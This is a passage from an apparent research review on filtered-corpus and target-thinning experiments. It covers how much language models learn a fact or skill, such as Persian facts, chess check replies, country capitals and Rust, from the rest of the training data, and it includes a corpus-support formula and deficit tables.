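| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
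| Without random sentences unrelated to the facts | 7.79% | 47.2% |

Deleting only the sentences that named both subject and object left accuracy much higher than deleting every mention of the subject. The random deletion shows that the amount of text removed doesn't explain the larger drop. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned some facts from whole documents, where Einstein might appear in one sentence and Princeton in the next.

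Some of the surviving knowledge could have come from English instead. Looking only at facts that the model got wrong in English reduces that possibility. The model answered 30.1% of these correctly in Persian after the narrower deletion, compared with 24.4% after the broader one. Each figure covers only about 240 facts and one trained model, so the gap could be chance. The difference over all 500 facts is firmer evidence that the narrower filter was insufficient.

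Deleting every mention of a subject also removes its name from the Persian text. To test whether this explained the larger drop, the researchers replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones containing the name. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%, so unfamiliar names probably weren't the main cause. Because even the broadest deletion leaves the English text in place, a failure in Persian shows only that the Persian text was necessary for answering in Persian.

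### How much the rest of the corpus teaches

Deleting text also removes the context it provided for other predictions. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) avoid this with a method they call target thinning, which keeps all the text as input and removes only selected individual next-token targets from the loss.

Their main example is a model trained on records of chess games, with one token per move. In about 7% of positions, the player to move is in check and must get the king to safety. The researchers kept a fraction $f$ of those moves as targets and left the rest out of the loss, but every move stayed in the model's input. Keeping 10% of the targets had the same effect as keeping them all and giving each a data weight of 0.1.

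The skill score is the model's probability for legal escapes from check, divided by its total probability for those escapes and for moves that leave the king in check. Comparing models with the same background loss (the loss on held-out predictions other than the thinned targets) separates the effect of the missing targets from general progress.

Their formula assumes that the odds of a correct prediction (its probability divided by the probability of an error) combine what the skill's own targets teach with what everything else teaches. At background loss $L$,

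$$\text{odds}(L, f) = f\,\text{odds}(L, 1) + (1 - f)\,\text{odds}(L, 0)$$

Here $f = 1$ describes a model that kept all the targets and $f = 0$ one that kept none. Marosi and Antal define corpus support, written $c$ here, by

$$\frac{c}{1 + c} = \frac{\text{odds}(L, 0)}{\text{odds}(L, 1)}$$

Corpus support is the contribution of the rest of the data, relative to what the skill's own targets add. If $c = 0.15$, the rest contributes 15% as much. Dividing the first equation by $\text{odds}(L, 1)$ and taking logarithms gives the expected change in log odds:

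$$\text{logit}\,p(L, f) - \text{logit}\,p(L, 1) = \ln\left(\frac{f + c}{1 + c}\right)$$

The result is never positive, and its size is the deficit from withholding the targets. For the chess models, corpus support fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats to about 0.015 at 1.85 nats. The formula then gives these deficits:

| Targets kept | Deficit when c = 0.15 | Deficit when c = 0.015 |
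|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| 10% | 1.53 | 2.18 |
| 3% | 1.85 | 3.12 |
| None | 2.04 | 4.21 |

The deficit widens as the models improve. A model without the targets can still improve by learning from other data, but the fully trained model learns faster. Suppose the fully trained model improves from a probability of 0.90 to 0.99 as corpus support falls from 0.15 to 0.015. A model without the targets would then improve from 0.54 to 0.59, and the deficit would grow from 0.36 to 0.40.

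The researchers calculated corpus support from models that had kept none of the targets and used it to predict the results for models that had kept some. Across 15 small chess models, the typical error was 0.039 on the log-odds scale with one value of $c$ for all positions. Using a separate value for each position, as the derivation implies, raised the error to 0.20, so the close fit doesn't confirm every assumption behind the formula. The predictions were less accurate for other skills, with errors of 0.26 to 0.80 for five of them and 1.7 for one involving nested brackets.

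The table also shows why a small leak in a filter can matter. A leak should be compared with the evidence removed, not with the whole corpus. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), another study of filtered text, treats a leakage rate of 30 sentences in 1.5 million, or 0.002%, as negligible. One of its filters removed only 0.067% of the sentences, so a leak of 0.002% would be about 3% of the relevant evidence. In the chess formula, when $c = 0.015$, keeping 3% of the targets instead of none triples the odds of a correct prediction, though grammar may follow a different curve.

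### Chess without checks

Because the thinned training sets still contained replies to check, Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games without any checks. They tested these models on the first check in other games. The models ranked the move played in the game highest among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. Evidently, the models needed little training on check to choose a good reply.

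Recognizing which replies are legal was harder. The researchers paired positions in which the same two moves were available, but one was legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. A model that ignored the board would always fail on one position of the pair. The models trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest. Fully trained models did so in 93% to 97%.

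Training on games with a check therefore made little difference to how well the models ranked the legal replies, but a much larger difference to how well they told legal moves from illegal ones. Each model size was trained with only one seed, but the second difference is large.

### Larger models

Most filtered-corpus experiments use models far smaller than current ones, and the chess results suggest that the effects may change with scale. Corpus support at a given background loss showed no trend with model size. However, larger models reach lower losses, where the formula predicts a larger deficit.

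The grammar results of Sindlinger and colleagues are partly consistent with this. As training data grew from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, the drop in accuracy rose from 16 to 32 points for negative polarity items and fell from 23 to 7 points for quantifiers after "there". Much of that fall comes from measuring accuracy in percentage points, because the same change in log odds moves accuracy less when it is close to 100%. In log odds, the drop for quantifiers stayed at about 1.6, while the drop for polarity items roughly doubled to 1.7.

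Marosi and Antal tested their formula on web-text models with seven billion parameters by withholding the targets that state a country's capital. For each of two seeds, they trained one model with all these targets, one with 30% of them and one with none. The predicted deficits for the 30% models had a typical error of 0.14 on the log-odds scale. The measured deficits differed by 0.31 between seeds, so the formula did well given the noise. Ignoring corpus support raised the error to 0.61. The test covered only one partial fraction, 30%, and one kind of fact.

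They also resumed training the two models that had seen no capital targets, this time with the targets restored. Starting from the last checkpoint, the models reached a set level of competence with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens that fully trained models had needed from the start. Neither reached it from any of the three earliest checkpoints. In one seed, the researchers also shuffled the capitals among countries. From the last checkpoint, the model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn these wrong capitals as to learn the real ones. The rest of the corpus had therefore prepared the model specifically for the real capitals.

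Filtering whole documents gave a similar result in a single run. The researchers reduced the share of documents about the programming language Rust to 3% of its usual level. At the same background loss, the filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model. After the documents were restored, the filtered model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model needed to reach the same accuracy. If the threshold is 70% accuracy, the filtered model needed the missing documents to reach it, even though other data had already taught it much of what it needed to learn Rust.
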